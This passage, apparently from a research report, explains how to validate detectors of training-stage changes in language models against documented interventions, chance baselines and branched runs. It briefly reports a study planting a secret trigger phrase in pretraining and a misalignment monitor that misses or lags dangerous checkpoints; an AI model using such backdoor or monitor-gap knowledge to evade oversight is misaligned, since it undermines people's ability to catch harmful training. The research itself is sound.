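The late events are also close together. Mid-training and long-context training take up only the last 2.5% of the tokens before fine-tuning. If checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, mid-training covers five of them and the long-context stage two or three. One burst of alarms at the end of the run could match three recorded dates, so the validator should treat those dates as one or two events. OLMo 2 has even fewer documented changes to test against. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 3.90 of its 4.05 trillion tokens before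 the only switch of data.

The Swiss Apertus models are a better test because their recorded changes are spread more widely. *Apertus* (2025) lists five data mixtures for the 70-billion-parameter model, with switches at 5, 9, 12 and 13.5 trillion tokens out of 15 trillion. The learning rate stayed constant between the warm-up and a final cooldown that began at 13.5 trillion tokens, so the first three switches changed the data without changing the learning rate. Stanford's Marin and LLM360's K2-V2 are also fully open, so their training records are a natural place to look for more documented changes.

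A recorded change may have little effect, so a detector that raises no alarm when it happens may be correct. For example, before choosing the later Apertus data mixtures, the developers tested candidates on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Replacing 30% of the original mixture with the best candidate raised average benchmark accuracy from 44.7% to 45.4%.

The log can also contain changes that the published model never went through. At about 8 trillion tokens, the developers of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model switched to FP8, a number format with only 8 bits, to speed up training. The loss rose by about 0.01 at once and much more after another 300 billion tokens. The developers then rolled back the change. A validator has to check whether the saved checkpoints come from the abandoned stretch or from the run that replaced it.

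### From a list of dates to a score

A long training log has an entry near almost any date, so the validator must compile the list of events before seeing the alarms. The work goes in this order:

1. One person lists the interventions from the training report, configuration files and code, without access to the alarms. The list includes restarts, rollbacks and merged checkpoints as well as planned stages.
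2. For each intervention, the same person writes down how long the detector should take to respond and sets a tolerance window around that time.
3. They combine interventions whose windows overlap into one event.
4. A second person runs the frozen detector on every checkpoint.
5. That person counts the events that have an alarm inside their window and lets each alarm match only one event.
6. They compare the count with the score that the same alarms would get at other positions in the run.

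The expected delay depends partly on the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients. In Apertus, the average of squared gradients keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so 1,000 steps after a switch of data, 37% of it still comes from the old data. The average of the gradients themselves keeps 99.99% per step, so the old data's share takes 10,000 steps to fall to 37%. The updates can therefore keep adjusting for thousands of steps, and a detector based on the weights may peak long after the switch. The delay was even longer in the FP8 trial, where most of the damage appeared 300 billion tokens after the change.

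An intervention cannot trigger an alarm dated before it, unless the detector averages over later checkpoints or the intervention's date was coarsely rounded. The window for matching alarms to an intervention should therefore lie mostly after the recorded date. For the same reason, this test cannot measure how far in advance a detector warns of a change.

An alarm that matches no documented change is not necessarily false, because a model can change abruptly while its training recipe stays the same, as with the swings in OLMo 3's scores that had no documented cause. Intervention alignment therefore measures how many known changes a detector catches, but estimating the false-alarm rate still requires negative runs.

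### How many matches chance produces

Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints and three documented events, and the tolerance is two checkpoints on either side. Each event then has a window of five checkpoints, or 5% of the run. If a detector places *m* alarms at random, the chance that at least one falls in a given window is $1-0.95^m$. Treating the three events as independent gives

$$P(\text{all three match})\approx(1-0.95^m)^3$$

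The events are not quite independent, because an alarm in one window is not available for another. For alarms at *m* different checkpoints, an exact count gives slightly different figures:

| Random alarms | One given event matches | All three match (formula) | All three match (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 6% | 6% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 87% | 66% | 80% |

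Matching every documented change is good evidence for a detector that raised five alarms but weak evidence for one that raised twenty, because more alarms make chance matches more likely. A claim that a detector "found all the documented changes" therefore means little without the total number of alarms.

Adjusting the window after seeing the alarms weakens the test. Widening it from five checkpoints to ten raises the chance that five random alarms match all three events from about 1% to about 7%.

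Matching one documented event is rarely enough to validate a detector. The singular-value gap of a GPT-2 model changed position when its training text switched at step 17,800, but five random alarms would match a single event 23% of the time under the rules above. The evidence would be much stronger if the gap had changed position only once in the whole run.

Real alarms tend to come in clusters, which random placement ignores. A fairer comparison shifts all the alarms together, keeping their spacing. Suppose the events are at checkpoints 30, 50 and 85, and the alarms are at 9, 31, 50, 58 and 86, so that all three events have a match. The validator shifts every alarm by the same number of checkpoints, moving any that pass the end back to the start, and repeats this for all 100 possible positions. All three events match at the original position and at shifts of −2, −1 and +1, which is 4% of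 the positions.

Counting matches in this way can give a less accurate detector a better result. If the alarms had been exactly on the events, shifts of up to two checkpoints either way would still match, so five positions would succeed and the result would be 5%. If the alarms had been at 28, 50 and 87, only the real position would succeed, and the result would be 1%.

Using the sum of the distances from each event to its nearest alarm as the score removes this problem. In the example, the real total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Only one other position, a shift of −1, has a total of 2 or less (its total is 1), so the result is 2 of the 100 positions, or 2%. Exact alignment would give 1%, the lowest value possible with 100 positions.

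Shifting the alarms also assumes that they are equally likely at any point in the run, which is false for most detectors because models change fastest early in training. Any detector that fires often in the first few percent of training will match the end of warm-up. The validator can leave out this event or test it separately by shifting alarms only within the early part of the run.

### What researchers have found at recorded changes

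Several studies report changes in a model near a recorded intervention, but they do not compare the match with chance.

The peak at the end of Pythia's warm-up is the clearest example. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal activity. They measured the angle between the directions that these classifiers used at consecutive checkpoints, where 0° means no change and 90° means completely different directions. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20°. It peaked near step 2,000, where they place the end of the warm-up.

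This is one match with one event, and much else was changing at the time: induction heads and several other circuits form in Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The peak is also a small feature on a long plateau, where the public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The angle may have peaked because the weights were moving fastest, because the models were learning grammar fastest, or both. The pattern was similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.94, but all the sizes share the same warm-up.

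OLMo 3 can be used to test whether the schedule causes a signal. Warm-up lasts 2,000 steps in both model sizes, but the larger model's batches are twice as big, so its warm-up ends at 16 billion tokens instead of 8 billion. A signal driven by the schedule should peak at the same step in both models. Outsiders can only run this test where public checkpoints exist, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* notes that OLMo 3 has none near the earliest turning point in its learning of word forms.

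Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed models through both pretraining and fine-tuning. Their main measure was RankMe, the estimate of effective dimensions. If the *i*th main direction carries a share *pᵢ* of the variation, then

$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

RankMe is 2 for two equal directions and 1.4 for two directions with shares of 90% and 10%. During pretraining of both Pythia and OLMo 2 models, RankMe collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew by a factor of two to three, and later shrank again.

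The early collapse coincided with the warm-up, but the warm-up may not have caused it. The same sequence appeared in a simple linear model when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer internal dimensions than classes. There, the common classes separated first and the rare ones later. The collapse in real models could therefore happen because they learn frequent tokens first. Training with a longer warm-up would show whether the collapse lasts longer too.

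The pattern was clearer in fine-tuning. In an 8-billion-parameter model, RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning, rose again during preference training, and fell during reinforcement learning. The reversal came at a recorded change of stage, which is good evidence that RankMe responds to the type of training. A detector that looks for turning points would find the start of reinforcement learning but miss the start of preference training, since RankMe rose both before and after it.

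Behaviour also changed during reinforcement learning, although the direction depended on the test. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. An event defined as "the model gets better at mathematics" would therefore be present only under the 16-attempt test. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

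### Stages that leave behaviour almost unchanged

A new stage of training does not always change a model's behaviour much. Researchers scored the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after each stage on questions that force a choice between two values, such as following a request and protecting the user. The largest changes came from supervised training to follow instructions, which made the model more cautious, and from preference training, which made it less cautious again. Reinforcement learning had very little effect on the values the model expressed.

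*Value Drifts* (2025) reached a different result for preference training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' values, and preference training with widely used datasets hardly altered them because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers built artificial data with a wider gap between the values in the two answers, preference training did override the earlier values.

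The start of preference training therefore reliably dates a change in the recipe, but not a change in the model's values. Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose during this stage, so an alarm based on RankMe could match the recorded date in a run where the model's values barely changed. To judge such an alarm, the validator needs to test the model's behaviour before and after that date.

### Detectors that respond to the intervention

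The first half of *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe's work on grokking, shows how badly this confusion can mislead. It used 466 training runs of either small transformers on modular arithmetic or simple networks on handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe changed the training recipe to encourage useful internal representations or to hold the size of the weights fixed. These changes moved the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

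This is why Howe's label-free indicator lost its 34,200-step lead time when retested. Within individual runs, it was mostly detecting these interventions.

A simple case shows how this produces a long lead time. Suppose an experimenter changes the recipe at step 1,000 and the network generalises at step 36,000 as a result. A detector that responds only to the change will fire shortly after step 1,000 and appear to give almost 35,000 steps of warning. It would fire at the same time if the change had no effect on generalisation. To tell the two apart, the validator needs runs in which the recipe and the ability vary separately:

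| Run | Alarm if the detector responds to the recipe | Alarm if it responds to the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe changes, ability appears | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe changes, ability does not appear | Yes | No |
| Recipe stays the same, ability appears | No | Yes |
| Recipe stays the same, ability does not appear | No | No |

Comparing alarms with documented changes to training in a single run mostly produces cases from the top two rows. Without a test of the ability, the validator cannot tell which of the two rows applies.

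Conversely, a detector can stop giving warnings when the training recipe changes. Weight size predicted grokking well in Howe's ordinary runs, but when Howe fitted the predictor to those runs and tested it on runs with altered recipes, its median lead time fell to zero. The altered recipes held the weights at sizes that ordinary networks never had when they generalised. Howe's forecaster that combined several signals failed in these runs for the same reason.

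Howe's repair combined a probe of what the network had learned with a range of weight sizes within which generalisation is possible, taken from earlier research instead of fitted to these runs. Under the changed recipes, the combined rule kept 12,400 steps of warning, about 53% of the delay before generalisation, and missed no events. This is good evidence that a rule based on a known mechanism transfers better than a fitted threshold, at least for grokking. This approach does not help with abilities whose mechanism is unknown.

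These results mean that a documented change can be a reason to recalibrate a detector as well as a chance to test it. If a detector raises no alarm after mid-training starts, there may have been nothing to detect, or its threshold may no longer suit the new data.

### Changes that arrive together

Developers often change several things at once, and in those cases matching an alarm to a date does not identify the cause. When the developers of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model switched its data at 7 trillion tokens, they also doubled the batch size. In both Apertus models, the last switch of data coincided with the learning-rate cooldown.

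The long-context stage in *ArchSpace* (2026), a study that compares model designs, is a typical example of several changes made at once. Each run restores the weights and optimiser state from the end of pretraining, then trains on about 10 billion tokens of long documents. The context grows from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and the learning rate gets a new warm-up of 200 updates and a new decay. For models built like OLMo 3, but not those built like Qwen3.5, the stage also rescales the position encoding in some layers. An alarm at the start of the stage could come from the data, the context length, the learning rate or the position encoding. Comparing the two designs would give a hint about whether the position encoding was responsible.

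A detector that compares weights from one checkpoint to the next could fire at a merged checkpoint even if the model had learned nothing new, because no training step leads to the merged weights. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model has such a checkpoint because its developers ran mid-training twice in parallel and then merged the two models. The fine-tuning stages add another break, because the developers tried four learning rates in parallel and the published series follows the one they kept.

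Controlled experiments can change the data alone. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens of web text. At set points they mixed in specialised data, while a control model continued on web text for the same number of tokens with every other setting the same. They then fine-tuned each model and measured its loss on several tasks. For the largest model, the average losses over five seeds were:

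| Data mixed into pretraining | Loss on Python code | Loss on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| Code, 20% | 1.888 | 0.927 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 2.175 | 0.851 |
| Instructions, 5% | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| Higher-quality web text, 20% | 2.175 | 0.943 |

The instruction and web-text mixtures are recorded changes that had almost no effect on these two abilities. They belong in the second row of the earlier table, where the recipe changes and the ability does not. If a detector of coding ability fires as strongly when instruction data arrives as when code arrives, it is responding to the change in data.

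These runs are imperfect controls because the mixtures were introduced at different times. Code entered after about 6,000 steps, mathematics after 20,000 and the other mixtures after 40,000, because the researchers had too little of some kinds of data to start sooner. They also found that the time of introduction affects the benefit, so some of the difference between mixtures may come from timing. The losses are for the fine-tuned models, so a validator would also have to test the checkpoints around each switch.

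### Branching from the same checkpoint

A validator can largely isolate the effect of a change by continuing training twice from one checkpoint, once with the change and once without. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) used this design on small transformers learning addition modulo 97, tripling weight decay for 200 steps and then restoring it.

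The two branches differed only in the pulse. They began with the same weights and optimiser state, and they trained on identical batches in the same order. Truong first ran one unmodified branch twice on three checkpoints and confirmed that the results were bit-for-bit identical, so any difference between the branches had to come from the pulse. The response was the difference between the branches' test losses, on a logarithmic scale, 500 steps after the start.

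Each of 114 checkpoints went through this three times with different random batches. Truong then compared how much the response varied between checkpoints with how much it varied between repeats of the same checkpoint:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}=\frac{0.1334}{0.1334+0.0095}=0.93$$

A value of 1 would mean that the same checkpoint always responds the same way. The 95% interval was 0.89 to 0.97, from ten pairs of training runs not used to design the experiment. The value fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, because the random choice of batches had more time to affect the result. In this network, a single branch reliably measures a pulse's effect after 500 steps, but a validator who waits 2,000 steps would have to average several branches.

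Truong did not test detectors, but the design is well suited to testing them. The validator runs the detector on both branches and compares their test losses. An alarm is a response to the pulse if it appears only in the pulse branch, not in both. The comparison of test losses shows whether the pulse also changed the ability.

Truong's results also suggest that a detector calibrated on how one run reacts to a change may be unreliable on another, although they come from one task and one kind of pulse. Truong computed 15 internal measurements at each checkpoint, covering the weights, the representations and the gradients. Within a run, these gave information about how a checkpoint would respond to a pulse, beyond what its loss and the size of its weights gave. Truong then used them to find checkpoints in other runs that would respond alike. The matches improved by 16.1%, but 30% of the control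 tests, which shuffled the extra information between runs, did at least as well.

Branches are practical even for large models if the effect appears quickly. With batches of 8 million tokens, as in the larger OLMo 3 model, 500 steps use about 4 billion tokens. Three pairs of branches from each of ten checkpoints would need about 240 billion, or 4–5% of the pretraining tokens. However, nobody has shown that 500 steps are enough in a model of that size. Runs are also harder to repeat exactly on a large cluster, so the validator should run two unmodified branches and use the difference between them as the noise level.

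Branching can also separate changes that arrived together. For the Apertus switch that changed both data and batch size, four branches are enough:

| Branch | Data | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Old | Old |
| Data only | New | Old |
| Batch only | Old | New |
| Both | New | New |

Testing every combination of three simultaneous changes would take eight branches. Developers already do part of this work. The Apertus tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model included a branch that kept the old data during a learning-rate cooldown, which isolated the effect of the new data. But every branch lowered the learning rate, so these tests did not isolate the effect of the cooldown.

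### Planting changes inside one run

A validator can also create documented events. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into one pretraining run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments modified 3.7 billion of the run's 210 billion tokens, or 1.8%. One experiment added texts about invented people and things, so the model could learn about them only from those texts. Another taught the model to repeat its prompt when given a secret trigger phrase.

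Experiments planted in the same training run could affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this before the main run by continuing training from existing checkpoints, and found the interactions negligible. The main run reproduced the results of five earlier studies that had each used separate training runs, and the experiments barely changed the model's overall performance.

Most of the planted data was spread evenly through training, so it provides no dates for a detector to find. Two experiments come closer to providing them. In one, the researchers tracked the probability the model gave to particular batches of text. This probability jumped as soon as the model trained on a batch, then fell back much of the way. These jumps have exact dates but do not last, so a detector of lasting transitions should ignore them.

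In the other, a control program tested the model's knowledge of the invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often they appeared to make that knowledge follow a target curve. By the end, the measure of knowledge was 0.05 against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. A validator could use the same method to aim for a sudden rise in knowledge of one set of facts and a gradual rise in knowledge of another. A good detector would date the sudden rise and raise no alarm during the gradual one.

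Planted events allow a more exact comparison with chance than stage boundaries do. If the validator picks the times of the planted events at random, the probability of getting a given number of matches by chance can be calculated exactly, regardless of when the detector tends to raise alarms. Developers choose stage boundaries for practical reasons, often near the end of the run, so the comparison is only approximate for those boundaries.

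The main weakness is that the planted changes are small. The invented facts took up 26 million tokens, about 0.01% of the run, so a detector could miss them and still catch a large change in ability. The validator can plant sets of different sizes and report the smallest one the detector finds. It would also be unfair to aim the detector's prompts at the planted facts, because a developer looking for an unknown ability would not know what to ask about.

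### Suppressing the structure behind a transition

Some older experiments prevented a transition. Chen and colleagues, for example, used a penalty to stop BERT from forming the attention pattern behind its gain in grammar. If a detector raises an alarm when this pattern forms in the normal run, the alarm should disappear in the penalised run. If it remains, it must have another cause.

The penalty changes the training recipe and affects more than the attention pattern it targets. Chen and colleagues found that this pattern competes with other useful features, and that briefly suppressing it can improve the model. New structures may therefore form in its place, and a detector could correctly raise an alarm for one of them.

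A validator can check whether the penalty directly changes the detector's signal by running a sham version, which penalises an unrelated attention pattern by the same amount. The alarm should remain under the sham penalty and disappear under the real one. If it disappears under both, the penalty has probably changed the signal directly, and the missing alarm is not evidence about the attention pattern.

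## A worked judgement of one detector on one large run

In this invented example, a developer trains one large language model and saves 200 evenly spaced checkpoints. The training log records two interventions after warm-up. The developer replaces some of the web text with code at checkpoint 100 and starts lowering the learning rate at checkpoint 160.

A validator tests a detector that compares the model's outputs at the two checkpoints before a date with those at the two checkpoints after it. Before computing any alarms, the validator chose the settings on smaller models, froze them, and set a tolerance of ±2 checkpoints to match the averaging. The validator also has three small sister runs with different seeds and the same warm-up. These runs keep the original data and a constant learning rate to the end, so they never go through the two interventions.

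The detector raises six alarms on the large run:

| Alarm (checkpoint) | Other evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Warm-up ended at checkpoint 3, and all three sister runs have an alarm here | Reproducible, probably due to the schedule |
| 48 | No recorded change, but all three sister runs have an alarm within two checkpoints | Reproducible, cause unknown |
| 77 | The outputs are back to normal at checkpoint 78 | Not a lasting transition |
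| 101 | The data changed at checkpoint 100 | Matches an intervention |
| 132 | No recorded change and no matching alarm in the sister runs | Unresolved |
| 161 | The learning rate started to fall at checkpoint 160 | Matches an intervention |

### Judging the six alarms

The alarm at checkpoint 77 is the easiest to judge. The validator compares checkpoints 76 and 78 directly, as Arnold and colleagues did with the odd Pythia checkpoints, and finds almost no difference, so checkpoint 77 is an outlier. The alarm still belongs in the total. If a detector raised ten such alarms and the validator counted only its other six, the chance of matching both interventions at random would appear to be 2%, when it is 11% with all 16 alarms.

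The alarms at 101 and 161 are the best evidence in the run. Six alarms placed at random would match a given intervention about 14% of the time and both about 2% of the time. The sister runs had no interventions and raised no alarms at those dates. This suggests that the interventions caused the alarms, although the sister models are much smaller.

A detection can match a recorded change in training even if the model's abilities did not change. According to the log of Marin's 8-billion-parameter run, the developers doubled the length of the periodic drops in the learning rate at step 200,000. Loss then fell on some evaluation texts but rose markedly on others, including Reddit and 4chan posts. The developers traced the rise to texts that ended with a space, unlike the training data. A detector run on those losses would have fired at a recorded change because of this formatting difference.

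The alarm at checkpoint 4 recurs in every sister run, but so does the warm-up, so the recurrence is weak evidence of a sudden change in the network. The alarm at checkpoint 48 is more interesting because nothing in the schedule changes there. It is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but a detector can also raise an alarm at the same checkpoint in every run when the outputs only drift smoothly. The validator should therefore rerun the detector on heavily smoothed outputs.

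The same changes also often recur in runs that are trained differently. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied the order of the data while keeping the architecture, optimiser settings and data source fixed. A five-state hidden Markov model gave the same training map for every order, but the runs spent different amounts of time in each state. Finding the same sequence of changes in a sister run is therefore weaker evidence than seeing an alarm move when the pace of learning changes.

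The alarm at 132 could be a false alarm or a real change that nobody has identified. If each sister run also raised one stray alarm that passed the outlier check, and the large run has the same average rate, the large run has a 63% chance of at least one stray alarm. One stray alarm would therefore not be surprising. The estimate is rough because it comes from three small models. Those models never saw the code data, so their alarm rate can't rule out a delayed effect of the switch at checkpoint 100.

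The validator can test the checkpoints around 132 for lost abilities as well as new ones. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost its induction heads, as their score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. If the tests find nothing, the alarm remains unresolved.

The run therefore supports the claim that the detector responds to changes in training, but it does not show that the detector identifies when abilities change or gives advance warning of those changes.

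### How the verdict could change

If the last alarm had come at checkpoint 164 instead of 161, only one intervention would have a match under the frozen tolerance. Six random alarms match at least one of the two interventions about 26% of the time. A validator who then widened the tolerance to ±4 could report two matches, but random alarms match both interventions about 5% of the time at ±4, compared with 2% under the frozen tolerance. Even 5% understates the chance if the validator adjusted anything else. At ±10, random alarms match both about 22% of the time.

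The verdict is also weaker if the developer changes the data and the learning rate together at checkpoint 100. That leaves only one event to match, so the chance of a random match is 14%, and the alarm at 161 becomes another alarm that matches no event. The developer also couldn't tell from a match which change caused the alarm without training branches that made each change separately.

Marin changed the data mixture and raised the learning rate tenfold over the same 2,000 steps in one phase of its 8-billion-parameter run. Its permanent checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, so they cannot show which change had an effect first. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a similar overlap, in which training restarts on new data while the learning rate falls to zero.

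Gradual schedules are even harder to use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) plots the metrics of an 8-billion-parameter model beside three training schedules so that readers can compare them by eye. One interpretability metric rises sharply in the last third of training, when the masking schedule is reaching its hardest stage and the other two have moved far from their starting values. The masking schedule rises in a straight line throughout training, so it has no specific date to match with a turning point in a metric.

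The chance calculation also assumes that the developer chose the intervention dates without looking at the model. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on three English-French models, says the developers changed the learning rate and data mixture whenever evaluation scores stopped improving. A detector that responds to flattening scores would fire near those dates even if the interventions had no effect. Its alarms might come slightly earlier and look like advance warnings. The validator should find out why each intervention happened and exclude any made in response to a signal the detector also uses.

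### Combining checks without counting them twice

The validator could repeat the test with new prompts or compute the score from the weights instead of the outputs. These checks use the same checkpoints, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If two checks have equally noisy scores with correlation ρ, the average of the two has (1 + ρ)/2 times the variance of one. At ρ = 0.8, adding the second check reduces the variance by only 10%.

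*A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) warns that treating such checks as independent can be badly misleading. If a validator adds up ten normally distributed scores with pairwise correlations of 0.8 as though they were independent, a test meant to give 5% false positives gives about 28%.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives a rule that works when the correlation is unknown. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which here is that the alarms fall at random. The validator can assign a score of 50 if both interventions have a match and 0 otherwise. Random alarms would score 50 about 2% of the time, so the average is 1. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of an e-value of 50 or more is at most 1 in 50.

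Suppose three sets of prompts each give two matches, and so an e-value of 50. Multiplying the e-values gives 125,000 and averaging them gives 50. Only the average is safe to use, because we don't know how correlated the three results are. If one set misses an intervention, the average falls to 33. Repeating the test with new prompts therefore shows that the result does not depend on the prompts, but does not strengthen the evidence against chance.

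Multiplying e-values is valid for independent tests, such as a second training run with interventions at new, randomly chosen times. But a single 0 makes the whole product 0, however strong the other evidence is. Ramdas and Wang describe a safer version, which stakes only part of the evidence on each test. With half at stake, each e-value *e* becomes 0.5 + 0.5*e*, so a match with *e* = 50 and a miss with *e* = 0 give 25.5 × 0.5 = 12.75 instead of 0. The validator has to choose the stake before seeing that test's result.

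| Extra check | What it shares with the original test | How to combine the e-values |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Weights, schedule and detector | Average |
| A score computed from the weights | Weights and schedule | Average |
| Sister runs with the same interventions | Schedule and detector | Average |
| New run with interventions at random times | Detector | Multiply |

These rules deal with shared chance errors but not with a bias that affects every check. Epidemiologists face the same problem. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend comparing approaches whose main biases are unrelated and, ideally, point in opposite directions. They say that applying several statistical methods to one dataset does not meet this standard, because the same confounding can affect all of them.

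To test the detector, the validator could train two more sister models, switching the data at checkpoint 60 in one and 140 in the other. Alarms caused by the switch would move with it, while those caused by smooth drift would mostly stay at the same checkpoints. Adding more signals would not be enough, because most of the signals Kakati tracked favoured the declining image models, and a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

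### A ladder of claims

A validation can support four increasingly useful claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The detector responds to changes in training. This requires a frozen rule and more alarms at documented interventions than chance would produce.
2. It dates changes in behaviour. This requires a separate test of the behaviour, with a criterion fixed in advance, and runs in which the recipe changes but the behaviour does not.
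3. It tracks differences between runs. This requires many runs with the same recipe, checkpoints close enough to tell their events apart, and alarms that come earlier in the runs that change earlier.
4. It warns in advance at a known false-alarm rate. This requires fresh runs, lead times, relevant negative runs and a comparison with a simple baseline such as the loss.

The invented run supports only the claim that the detector responds to training. The misalignment monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built can date changes in behaviour but does not reliably warn of them. In 24 test runs that became misaligned, it fired before the misalignment threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead was zero. They recommend it mainly for deciding when to run fuller tests, because it takes little compute.

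Comparing harmful and harmless training on the same prompts gives the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about behaviour. In the Llama model, harmless training moved internal activity 72% as far as harmful training did, but the monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. In the main test, all five false alarms came from runs that later became misaligned. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe had a false alarm, so if the runs are independent, the false alarm rate for such runs is below about 22% with 95% confidence.

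Three sister runs are too few to show that a detector tracks differences between runs. Two unrelated rankings of three runs agree perfectly one time in six. With five runs, the chance is 1 in 120.

Advance warning is the hardest claim to support. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested spectral signals on healthy and degrading branches of language-model training. It calibrated the alarms on two seeds and tested them on the third, in all three combinations. The pre-specified alarm fired on the healthy test branch every time, even with thresholds 12 to 20 standard deviations wide, because healthy seeds differed from one another by more than the noise within each seed. Loss on held-out text detected the degradation at least as early as the spectral signals in almost every comparison.

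A known error rate also applies only to models like those it was measured on. Nghiem and colleagues' main monitor, calibrated on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's data reduced the miss rate to 16%.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it allows |
|---|---|
| Alarms match interventions only after the validator widens the tolerance | None yet; it is a hypothesis for the next run |
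| Alarms recur in sister runs with the same schedule | The dates are reproducible |
| Frozen alarms match separate interventions more often than chance | The detector responds to changes in training |
| Frozen alarms match, but data and learning rate changed together | The detector responds to the combined change |
| Alarms match a separate behavioural test, and stay silent when only the recipe changes | The detector dates changes in that behaviour |
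| Alarm order follows event order across many runs | The detector tracks differences between runs |
| Frozen alarms precede events in fresh runs and are rare in negative runs | The detector warns in advance, with a stated false-alarm bound, for similar models |

### What a validation report should disclose

- **The frozen rule and everything tried before it.** Howe lists eleven failed rules and predictions, four of which met criteria for abandoning an approach that Howe had set in advance. Howe also points out that the record of these commitments is in a public repository, not with an independent third party.
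- **When the validator defined the event.** Kakati chose the rule for dating a decline after inspecting most of the runs, says so, and applied it unchanged to later ones.
- **Every alarm**, including outliers, with its distance from the nearest event, the tolerance, and the probability of as good a match by chance.
- **A complete log of interventions, with the reason for each.** Small ones matter too. In its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin tightened the limit on gradient size at about step 56,400 and added a limit on update size at step 72,233, both in response to loss spikes.
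- **Gaps and contradictions in that log.** *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, admits that nobody can fully reconstruct the changes to its data difficulty schedule. Marin's 8-billion-parameter log gives one increase in batch size as 50% in one place and threefold in another.
- **The spacing of the checkpoints, and any checkpoints or runs left out.** Wang and colleagues, for example, excluded the runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalised early, from both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate.
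- **The negative runs:** how many there were, why the event could not happen in them, and the false-alarm rate per run with its upper bound.
- **Lead times together with missed events and false alarms**, and the same figures for a simple baseline.
- **What the checks share**, such as weights, prompts, data order or learning-rate schedule.
- **The models and recipes to which the claim applies.** Wang and colleagues limit theirs to transformers trained on modular arithmetic and say that their signal is not a universal predictor of grokking.
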